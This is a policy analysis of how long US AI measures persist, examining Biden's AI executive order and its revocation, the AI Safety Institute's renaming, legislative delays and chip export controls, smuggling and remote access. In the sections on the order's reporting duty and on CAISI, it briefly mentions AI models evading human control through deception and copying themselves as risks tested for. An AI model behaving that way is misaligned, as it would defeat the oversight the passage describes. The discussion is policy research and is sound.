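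Old orders can also distort the count of revocations. In 1986 Ronald Reagan signed a single order revoking more than 360 earlier ones, which the White House described as obsolete or inactive. These made up about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's original data, but revoking them didn't reverse any live policy. A high revocation rate therefore wouldn't prove that contested orders are fragile either.

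In their first year in office, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Donald Trump revoked eleven of Obama's. These were small shares of the hundreds each predecessor had signed, but they included the policies the new president most wanted to change. At every change of party in the White House from 1993 to 2021, for example, the new president reversed the policy on US foreign aid to organisations that provide abortions, much as presidents did with the union-dues orders.

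A planner should therefore base estimates of an AI order's survival on past orders that the next president's party openly opposed. The studies don't give a separate revocation rate for that group. Trump's revocation of Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office shows that the risk can be high, but one case can't establish a rate. For an order that both parties support, an estimate closer to the 85% would be more reasonable than the worked example's 30%.

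### How long AI legislation takes to pass

There are fewer measurements of lag. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. It focuses mainly on which risks and industries the documents cover, but it also gives the time from proposal to enactment for three measures.

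| Measure | What it concerns | Days from proposal to enactment |
|---|---|---|
| Flood Level Observation, Operations, and Decision Support Act, section 14 | A National Weather Service research fellowship that may cover AI | 664 |
| Artificial Intelligence Training for the Acquisition Workforce Act | AI training for federal purchasing staff | 445 |
| Countering Human Trafficking Act of 2021, section 4 | Changes to systems and processes used against trafficking | 435 |

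These three measures are selected examples, so they don't give an average for AI legislation, and they leave out every bill that failed. None of them puts safety duties on companies that build frontier AI, yet all took more than fourteen months. A law that large companies opposed would probably take longer, unless an emergency sped it up.

Counting from the introduction of the bill that finally passed can also leave out earlier attempts. The count restarts with each new Congress, so it can never go much above 730 days, even if supporters have been introducing versions of the bill for a decade. The flood measure's count, 664 days, was near that limit.

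A frontier AI bill introduced when the new Congress met in January 2027 would become law in March 2028 if enactment took 435 days, and in late October 2028 if it took 664. After that, companies would get time to prepare and an agency would need time to write detailed rules. The worked example's statute binds from mid-2029, which would leave only about eight months for both in the slower case.

Hung and colleagues compare these waits with the pace of AI development, where fewer than 100 days separated the releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. They worry that a law designed for the risks known when Congress proposed it may miss new ones by the time it passes, such as risks from many AI agents interacting.

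### Durability and lag on a short timeline

Most of the durability that Freitas-Groff measured comes too late to matter on a short timeline. If the critical period covers 2028 and 2029, the strict calculation counts only those two years, even if the law stays in force for a century. If the timeline runs to the late 2030s, the law has to survive for about a decade, and its advantage over a contested executive order is much larger.

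The lag before the law's duties start is a disadvantage on any timeline where the critical period might come first. An earlier start date would therefore help both advocates with short timelines and those with long ones. On the strict view, making the law harder to repeal in 2060 would help neither group.

Past referendums are a fairly good guide to whether a legislature will formally repeal an AI law within a few years. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence across policy topics and political leanings, and the obstacles to repealing a statute don't depend on its subject. But his explanation for this persistence depends on people losing interest, and AI is likely to attract more attention as it becomes more powerful. Companies subject to an AI law will also have a lasting financial reason to fight it. In his data, policies persisted less if they affected more people or had more news coverage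 before the campaign, so AI laws may be less durable than the average policy he studied.

A law can remain in force after it has stopped working. Freitas-Groff thinks policies are so persistent that technological change may limit their effects more than repeal does. He told a commenter that people who expect AI to transform everything may need to focus on when a policy will stop mattering. For example, an AI law might cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If developers later learn to build equally dangerous models with less, the law could still be in force in 2035 but apply to none of those models. Its survival term in the formula would be 1 even though its effect would be close to 0.

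## Biden's AI executive order, in force for less than fifteen months

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023. It gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks and required developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, hours after returning to office.

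Four questions determine how a policy like this fares in the value calculation.

| Question | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|
| How long did it take to adopt? | About three months from the first voluntary safety commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies, in July 2023 |
| When did its duties begin to bind? | 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed it |
| What ended it? | Revocation by a new president after 448 days, of which the duty on developers covered 360 |
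| What remained? | Published guidance, annual lists of the government's own AI uses, and a testing institute with a new name |

### What developers had to report

Most of the order was instructions to agencies. Axios' *What's next for the AI executive order* (2024) noted that the order largely did not aim to regulate the private sector. The main exception was section 4.2, which applied to any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model".

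The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined this as a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The model also had to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing these abilities.

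A company can't be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so the definition alone would have been hard to apply. The order therefore set a threshold based on computing power, which the Commerce Department could later change. It covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about eleven and a half days.

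Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their current and planned training runs. They had to disclose who held each model's weights (its learned parameters) and how the weights were protected. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software attacks and a model's ability to copy itself.

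Section 4.2 did not require companies to run any of these tests, and it gave officials no power to delay or block the release of a model that did badly on them.

Biden imposed these duties under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department argued in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that military suppliers would need to build advanced models into their products, so the government had to know who was developing such models, how reliable they were and how well companies protected them from cyberattack. Some Republicans in Congress called this a flawed use of the act, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

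Biden used an existing statute, the Defense Production Act, which saved the years that a new one might have taken. But the Act permits a president to collect this information without requiring it, so companies no longer had to provide it once a president no longer wanted it.

### One survey and an unfinished rule

The order gave Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting duty. Two days before the deadline, the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop these models. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) names Google and OpenAI among the developers that faced reporting requirements. By the order's first anniversary, companies had told Commerce about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024).

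Outsiders can't judge how useful those reports were, because the Defense Production Act protects them as confidential. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) reported that little was publicly known about how the information exchanges worked in practice.

The duty reached very few companies. In September 2024 Commerce estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. The minimum computing threshold excluded "all or virtually all models in use", so much of what the government learned probably concerned models that companies were still planning or training. That suits a policy meant to give early warning. Commerce expected the duty to cover more companies as the technology advanced, although it could slow that growth by raising the thresholds.

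A single survey soon goes out of date. On 11 September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the department if it planned, within the next six months, to start a training run above the threshold or acquire a large cluster. Commerce would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. Commerce estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

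The rule never took effect. Public comment closed on 11 October, 101 days before the inauguration, and the Biden administration left office without publishing a final version. Trump then froze all pending rules. The freeze also applied to a January 2024 proposal that would have required US cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained large models on their machines.

Finishing the rule sooner would have made it harder to repeal, but might not have kept companies reporting. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed another (Federal Register, 2025) directing officials to identify any actions taken under Biden's order that stood in the way of American AI dominance. If an agency could not withdraw such an action immediately, it was to grant every exemption the law allowed in the meantime. A final reporting rule could therefore have formally stayed in force while no company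 had to comply with it.

### What ended, what changed and what stayed

The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the AI order. It gave no reason specific to AI, but Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, and his platform said it hindered innovation. *Trump's Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025), an article from the conservative think tank AEI, welcomed the revocation, arguing that Biden's "one-size-fits-all" approach threatened innovation and invited regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale, called the order too long but declined to name anything harmful in it, and said he strongly agreed with some parts.

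By then much of the order's work was over. The White House had reported that agencies completed every task due in the first year on schedule, though this was the administration's own count and did not measure whether the tasks reduced risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, as saying the order's work was complete "whether or not it's rescinded". That was true of the studies and guidance, but not of the reporting duty, which was useful only if companies kept reporting.

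| Part of the programme | Before the revocation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports to Commerce | Mandatory survey, January 2024 | Ended at once |
| Reporting rules for developers and cloud companies | Proposed in September and January 2024 | Frozen as drafts |
| Safeguards for the government's own use of AI | Memorandum M-24-10, March 2024 | Replaced by memorandum M-25-21 |
| Agencies' annual lists of their AI uses | New instructions, August 2024 | Continued under the same statute |
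| Pilot scheme giving researchers computing power | Launched January 2024; over 150 teams supported by October | Scheduled to run until January 2026 |
| NIST guidance on AI risks | Published by October 2024 | Already public |
| US AI Safety Institute | Agreements to test two developers' models, 2024 | Renamed and given new priorities, June 2025 |

SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the revocation halted the ongoing monitoring and reporting requirements, including those for dual-use foundation models. Companies were released from these requirements without any further step.

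The rewriting took longer. Trump's second order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. One of these, M-24-10, had required agencies to assess, test and monitor AI that could affect people's rights or safety. According to *A Call to Action*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Trump's AI Action Plan, released six months after that order, directed NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework was older than Biden's order, so the new administration's edits extended beyond the documents that Biden's order had produced.

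The new president could replace Biden's order and the memorandum M-24-10, but agencies still had to produce annual lists of their AI uses because Congress had required the lists. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) based the requirement on the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, Biden's order and M-24-10. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites the same act, along with an executive order from Trump's first term and M-25-21.

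### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The most important institution for frontier AI to survive the order's revocation was the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that Commerce set it up within NIST using powers it already had, though people often attribute it to Biden's order because the government announced both in the same week. Revoking the order therefore did not close the institute, but it did remove part of the justification for its work.

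On 3 June 2025 Commerce renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center would stay within NIST and keep its central method of making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating their models for national security risks. Commerce also assigned it to assess rival countries' AI systems, look for hidden "backdoors" in them, and oppose foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

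Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie says the new centre continues the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, sees a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and international competition.

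Both readings fit Commerce's statement. The testing continued, but Commerce told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It didn't mention AI that evades human control by deception, which Biden's order had also listed. CAISI could still study that danger, since the examples were not a complete list. But people who think loss of control is the main risk from very powerful AI have reason to consider the institute's survival only a partial success.

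### What the order would have been worth in 2024, 2026 or 2030

If the critical period had come in 2024, the order would have been in force throughout, and the reporting duty for all but the first 25 days of the year. Adoption and survival would both have been close to 1 in the formula, so the order's value would have depended on its effect. Officials would have known early about the largest training runs and learned some of what companies' own tests had found. Later in the year, the AI Safety Institute could also have tested two companies' models before release. If a report had revealed a dangerous model, the government would have needed the developer's cooperation or some other legal power to stop it. The order's effect would therefore have depended on what officials did with the information.

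If the critical period comes in 2026, the order's reporting requirement has no value because it was revoked, and only the order's lasting effects count. The largest is probably CAISI, which gave the government people who already knew how to test frontier models when Trump signed his own order on frontier AI testing that year. The revocation ended the requirement that companies describe their training plans in advance. Voluntary agreements are a weaker substitute, since a company that wants to hide something can decline to sign one.

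Even the order's lasting effects look small by 2030. Guidance written for the models of 2024 would be six years old, and the research pilot would be long over. CAISI might still exist, but it had no statute of its own when Commerce renamed it, so a later administration could close it or change its purpose again. The order would matter in 2030 mainly if it had made later laws easier or harder to pass.

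The order was a better bet in October 2023 than its short life suggests. Suppose an adviser at the time had given each party an even chance of winning the 2024 election, assumed that a Democratic president would keep the order, and given it a 10% chance of surviving a Republican one. The order would then have had a 55% chance of being in force in 2026 and, with the same odds at the 2028 election, about a 30% chance of being in force in 2030. These figures are illustrative, but the risk was known. *Key Takeaways*, the Bipartisan Policy Center's analysis of the order, warned that future presidents could revise or revoke such orders.

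### The dispute over bypassing Congress

Some advocates of AI safety legislation think pushing for the order was a mistake. They argue that it would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly, because a company could report that a model seemed dangerous and then release it anyway. Real protection would have required further laws, and those needed Republican votes. An executive order can't have co-sponsors from both parties, so in their view it tied AI safety to Biden and gave Republicans a reason to reject it. These critics would have preferred to draft bills, win support in both parties and have the bills ready in case a crisis made Congress willing to act.

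Defenders of the order reply that few people expected Congress to pass anything significant soon, which made executive action attractive to anyone who thought time was short. They also credit the order with drawing attention to safety tests and making it politically normal to regulate how companies train AI as well as how they sell it. They add that having to report bad test results gives a company a strong reason to fix the problem first.

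The critics are largely right about the order's contents. Its text gave officials no power to stop a release, and Commerce estimated that it covered at most 15 companies. The defenders' point about incentives is plausible but hard to test, because the reports were confidential. Confidentiality also weakens their point, since a company that reported a bad result would have faced pressure from officials but not from customers, investors or journalists.

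The record on Congress supports the defenders. The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023) observed that there was no comprehensive federal AI legislation when Biden signed the order, so the order can't have caused the inaction up to that point. That week, *Biden Took the First Step With AI Commitments* (2023), from the national security think tank CNAS, called on Congress to take up the work in the coming months. Thirteen months later, Axios reported that the incoming president would find little AI regulation on the books. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* likewise reported that Washington had struggled to advance federal AI laws. If advocates had waited for a statute, they would have had no reporting requirement in 2024.

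It is unclear whether the order made Congress less willing to act afterwards. Trump's campaign promise and the Republican objections to the Defense Production Act are evidence of a backlash against the order itself. But members of both parties sponsored bills to give the AI Safety Institute a legal basis and funding, and a coalition of more than 45 companies, universities and other groups supported the idea, which is evidence against a wider backlash. Congress did not pass those bills before Trump took office, even with industry support, so a bill imposing new duties on AI companies would probably have struggled even if Biden had never signed the order.

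The two criticisms are stronger together. In the worked example of an order and a statute, the case least favourable to the order is the one where the critical period comes late. In that case the order is worth 0.3 once adopted, and a statute that passes is worth 1.9. The order would have to lower the statute's chance of passing by about 16 percentage points, from 20% to 4%, before it did more harm than good. But if the order has only a fifth of the effect the example assumes, it is worth 0.06, and a drop from 20% to below 17% is enough. No one could detect a drop that small from the record of 2023 to 2025.

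## US chip export controls, whose effects can outlast the rule

Export controls on AI chips can still have an effect after they end, unlike the reporting duty in Biden's order or a duty to test models, because they leave companies short of chips. Developers need huge numbers of specialised chips to train and run frontier AI. If a US rule stops a Chinese company from buying 10,000 of them in 2024, the company still lacks those chips in 2025, even if the rule has ended by then. Every month of control adds to the shortfall, and the company needs time after a repeal to make it up.

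The shortfall that remains after repeal is part of *L*, the last term in the formula, which represents the lasting effect. This effect is smaller the longer after repeal the critical period comes, because newer chips soon make up most of the total.

An American lead in computing power lowers the risk of catastrophe if it gives the United States time to be careful, or if it keeps a reckless developer elsewhere from building a dangerous system first. It does little good if American companies use it to go faster. Much of the research on chip controls treats the lead as the goal, without examining whether it reduces that risk.

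### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, can change its rules quickly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these changes from the usual public notice, comment period and delayed start, as BIS noted in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A rule that tightens or loosens controls can therefore take effect on the day BIS publishes it.

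| Measure | Issued | Began to bind | What ended or weakened it | What remained in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First controls on AI chips | 7 October 2022 | Within two weeks | Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit the limits | In force, in a tighter form |
| Tighter limits | October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | Another redesigned chip, the H20; the H200 exception | In force for the most powerful chips |
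| AI Diffusion Rule | 15 January 2025 | Most duties were due on 15 May 2025 but never took hold | Commerce declined to enforce it | A few provisions |
| Licence requirement for the H20 | April 2025 | At once | Commerce allowed sales again in July 2025 | China's own limits on H20 imports |
| H200 exception (a relaxation) | 15 January 2026 | The same day | Chinese import limits; Nvidia stopped shipping | The chips already delivered |
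| Remote-access rule | 16 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | Nothing so far | In force |

The 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and how fast chips exchange data. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, soon offered China versions that exchanged data more slowly. BIS took a year to close this loophole with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the limit on data exchange, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. Both rules outlasted the Biden administration, which issued them, unlike its executive order on AI.

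Five days before Trump's inauguration, BIS published Biden's last chip rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with easier terms for close allies, and would have controlled exports of some models' weights. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. The four months allowed for compliance gave the new administration time to drop the rule before it had blocked any chip exports.

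The unenforced rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months and caused confusion about older requirements. In May 2026 BIS had to confirm that exporters still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

The H20 decisions show that a president can reverse a chip control without a change of government. The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In the meantime, China had cut off supplies of rare earth minerals and magnets. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the US had to resume chip sales to restart those shipments. Such a rule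 may not last even until the next inauguration, because the other side wants it lifted and the government can trade it for concessions.

On 8 December 2025 the administration announced it would also approve sales of Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip, which McGuire discusses in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The formal rule followed 38 days later. Under it, BIS decides licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. An independent American laboratory has to check the chips, and sales of a product to China can't exceed half of its sales in the United States.

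AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been only "minimal exports" of H200 chips to China. Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, so the US was not the only source of delay. China was admitting H200s only under its own import licences, and its first approvals, for ByteDance and Tencent, came in August, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in a single quarter before it stopped shipping them.

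The newest rule covers chips that Chinese companies use but don't own. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides companies based in China with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule and extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. In early December 2026 the H200 exception was still law, although Nvidia was not using it, and the newer Blackwell chips remained off limits to China.

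### How much computing power is at stake

Just before the administration announced its H200 decision, the think tank Institute for Progress estimated how much computing power the United States and China would each gain from AI chips made in 2026 (*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, 2025). With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unlimited H200 sales, it would gain between about 1.2 and 6.7 times as much.

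The calculation starts from China's own production, which the institute expected to be 1–2% of America's in 2026, and adds imports under nine scenarios, with Chinese subsidies of up to $15 billion. Part of the range comes from uncertainty about whether American developers will learn to use 4-bit numbers at scale. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise, while Hopper chips need at least 8 bits. If the developers succeed, their newer chips are worth more and the American lead is larger.

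In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated how many AI chips Huawei, China's leading designer of them, could produce with the memory it could make, stockpile or smuggle. Memory is the scarcest component for Chinese chipmakers. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would have enough for 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year, which came to 23 million H100-equivalents.

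IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that the January 2026 exception, which capped exports at half of US sales, would allow about 890,000 chips. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so full use of the cap would have matched Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire output. The Institute for Progress put the maximum at a million chips, about four times what it estimated China could make in the year. Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese production is therefore more than three times as high, partly because it includes chips built with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. Even on Epoch AI's higher figure, the exception could have doubled China's new supply.

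Actual sales fell far short of that. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the cap. The Institute for Progress had expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in large numbers because Beijing had not restricted them. Beijing then restricted them, so the relaxation changed the balance much less than the forecasts suggested.

The longer record is consistent with the controls having a large effect, but it can't separate that effect from other causes. Customs records and production data suggest that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Some of that gap would exist without the controls. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would probably have bought fewer chips anyway.

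### How fast the gap closes

How long a shortfall matters after sales resume depends on how fast chip sales grow and how long chips remain useful for frontier training. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The Institute for Progress finds that developers have used each recent generation of chips to train frontier models for roughly four years.

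Suppose a country would have bought 100 units of computing power in the first year of a control, and 2.5 times as much in each later year. The control cuts its purchases by 80% for two years and then lapses. The country buys 80 fewer units in the first year and 200 fewer in the second, or 280 fewer in total. After that, it buys what it would have bought without the control. Counting only chips from the previous four years gives these results.

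| Time since the control lapsed | Stock without the control | Stock with it | Shortfall | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 406 | 126 | 69% | 15 months |
| 6 months | 642 | 362 | 44% | 7–8 months |
| 1 year | 1,015 | 735 | 28% | 4 months |
| 2 years | 2,538 | 2,258 | 11% | 6 weeks |
| 3 years | 6,344 | 6,144 | 3% | 2 weeks |

The 280 units are still missing two years later, but by then they are a small part of a much larger stock. Chip controls leave a longer-lasting gap when hardware progress is slow. If the market grew only 1.5-fold a year, the shortfall would start at 55% and still be 25% after two years.

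The country could also catch up faster than the table suggests. It could make up all 280 units by buying 45% more than planned in the first year after the control lapsed, if it had the money and the suppliers had the chips. A partial relaxation would close the gap more slowly. Even with full use of the H200 exception, the country could have bought only an older generation of chips, and only up to a cap.

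For an advocate, a chip control's lasting effect is most valuable in the first year after the control is dropped. If a new president dropped a control in January 2029 and a critical period came that summer, the other country would still be more than seven months behind. By 2031 the control would have almost no remaining effect. The worked example's statute doesn't bind until mid-2029, and a chip control that had already been running for two years would cover much of the wait.

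### Chips already sold

A brief relaxation of the controls can also have effects that outlast it. US officials cannot recall chips from a data centre in Inner Mongolia, so those chips will keep running even if the controls are later tightened.

China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 ban, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia sold them legally, and the ban stopped only further purchases. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* lists them among the main parts of China's chip stock, alongside Huawei's chips and smuggled ones.

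Full use of the H200 cap would have had a larger effect. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, so 890,000 more would have raised its stock by around 45% in a year. The 80,000 or so that Nvidia may have sold in the quarter before it stopped would raise it by about 4%. The Chinese government was responsible for most of that difference, and US planners could hardly have counted on that.

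An advocate who expects the critical period in 2027 or 2028 should fight a one-year relaxation almost as hard as a permanent repeal, because chips sold in 2026 will still be useful then. Someone planning for 2035 can worry less about a short relaxation of chip sales, since those chips will be obsolete by then. Sales of chipmaking machines should still concern them, because a machine delivered during a short relaxation can keep producing chips for many years.

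### Smuggling and rented chips

Critics argue that the controls let through too many chips to create a real shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power.

It reached that figure in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were diverted. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each handles, which gives about 700,000. The agreement between the two is reassuring, but the first estimate depends heavily on a guess that investigators detect around a quarter of diversions.

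Smuggling weakens the controls but doesn't make them useless. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's stock, comparable to what the American company xAI had at the time, and they can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price. In the example above, if smugglers replaced a quarter of the blocked chips, the shortfall would be 52% instead of 69% when the control lapsed, and 21% instead of 28% a year later.

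Renting computing power abroad may be a bigger loophole. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent it legally from data centres outside China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that, after allowing for what American developers rent, Chinese companies could be using from 670,000 to 9 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents that the main American cloud providers hold. The top of that range is more than four times China's own stock, but the post's main conclusion is that nobody knows the real number. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad.

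BIS presented its November rule as the answer to this problem in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, so it is too early to know how much the rule will reduce remote access.

A control on renting chips has little lasting effect, because a customer who loses access can rent again within days of a repeal. This makes it more like a testing requirement than a ban on chip sales. Relaxing a rental control is also easier to reverse than relaxing a sales ban, because a government can order a data centre to cut off a customer, though it can't take back a model the customer has already trained.

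### The spur to Chinese chipmaking

A ban on American chips gives Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese ones, and the revenue from those sales helps Chinese chipmakers improve. If they eventually match Nvidia, the United States loses both the market and the power to restrict supply. There are already signs of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper, after the H20 restrictions interrupted Nvidia's exports.

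Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese chipmakers are limited by production capacity rather than demand. In an analysis of a proposed Blackwell sale, the Institute for Progress argues that these companies can't make AI chips at scale because the United States and its allies also restrict chipmaking equipment. If so, American sales would add to China's total chip supply instead of displacing Huawei's chips. The institute also predicted that Beijing would protect demand for domestic chips whatever Washington did, and Beijing's refusal of most H200 deliveries supports this prediction. The refusal also weakens the critics' argument, since it suggests that resuming sales no longer removes China's incentive to develop its own chips.

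The limits on Huawei look firm for the rest of this decade. If it had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could make in 2028, it would reach only about 11%. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Chinese developers also face unreliable software, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

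The controls' effects are much less certain after 2030. By then, China may have its own advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. Huawei plans to release its first AI chip with vertically stacked logic layers in 2030, to get around the limits of its older manufacturing processes. Nvidia's advantage in usable memory should already have narrowed from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

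The spur to China's chip industry is therefore also a lasting effect, but it is harmful from the American point of view and takes years to develop. It does almost no harm if the critical period comes in 2028, but by 2037 a decade of protected demand may have helped to build an industry that no American rule can reach.

Suppose the controls do 1 unit of good if the critical period comes before 2030 and 0.5 units of harm if it comes later. They are then worthwhile only if the chance of it coming before 2030 is above a third. But China wanted its own chip industry anyway, so the estimate of harm should count only the growth that the controls caused. If that reduces the harm to 0.1, the required chance falls to 9%. The restrictions on chipmaking machines slow the industry that the chip ban encourages, so people with long timelines have more reason to defend those restrictions than the chip ban.

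### Attempts to write the controls into statute

All of these controls rest on rules that BIS can change in a day, and Congress has tried to limit that freedom. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks sought to attach the GAIN AI Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Nvidia lobbied against the act with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the bill.

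A broader attempt has come much closer. By July 2026 lawmakers were moving to add three export-control bills to the next defence bill, and China protested (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval they needed to join the package, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. As of 5 December, neither chamber had passed the final text.

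The three bills suit different timelines. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would make smuggling harder by directing Commerce to require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips. The MATCH Act would be the most useful of the three if AI arrives late. It would tighten limits on chipmaking machines, including those from the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar rules.

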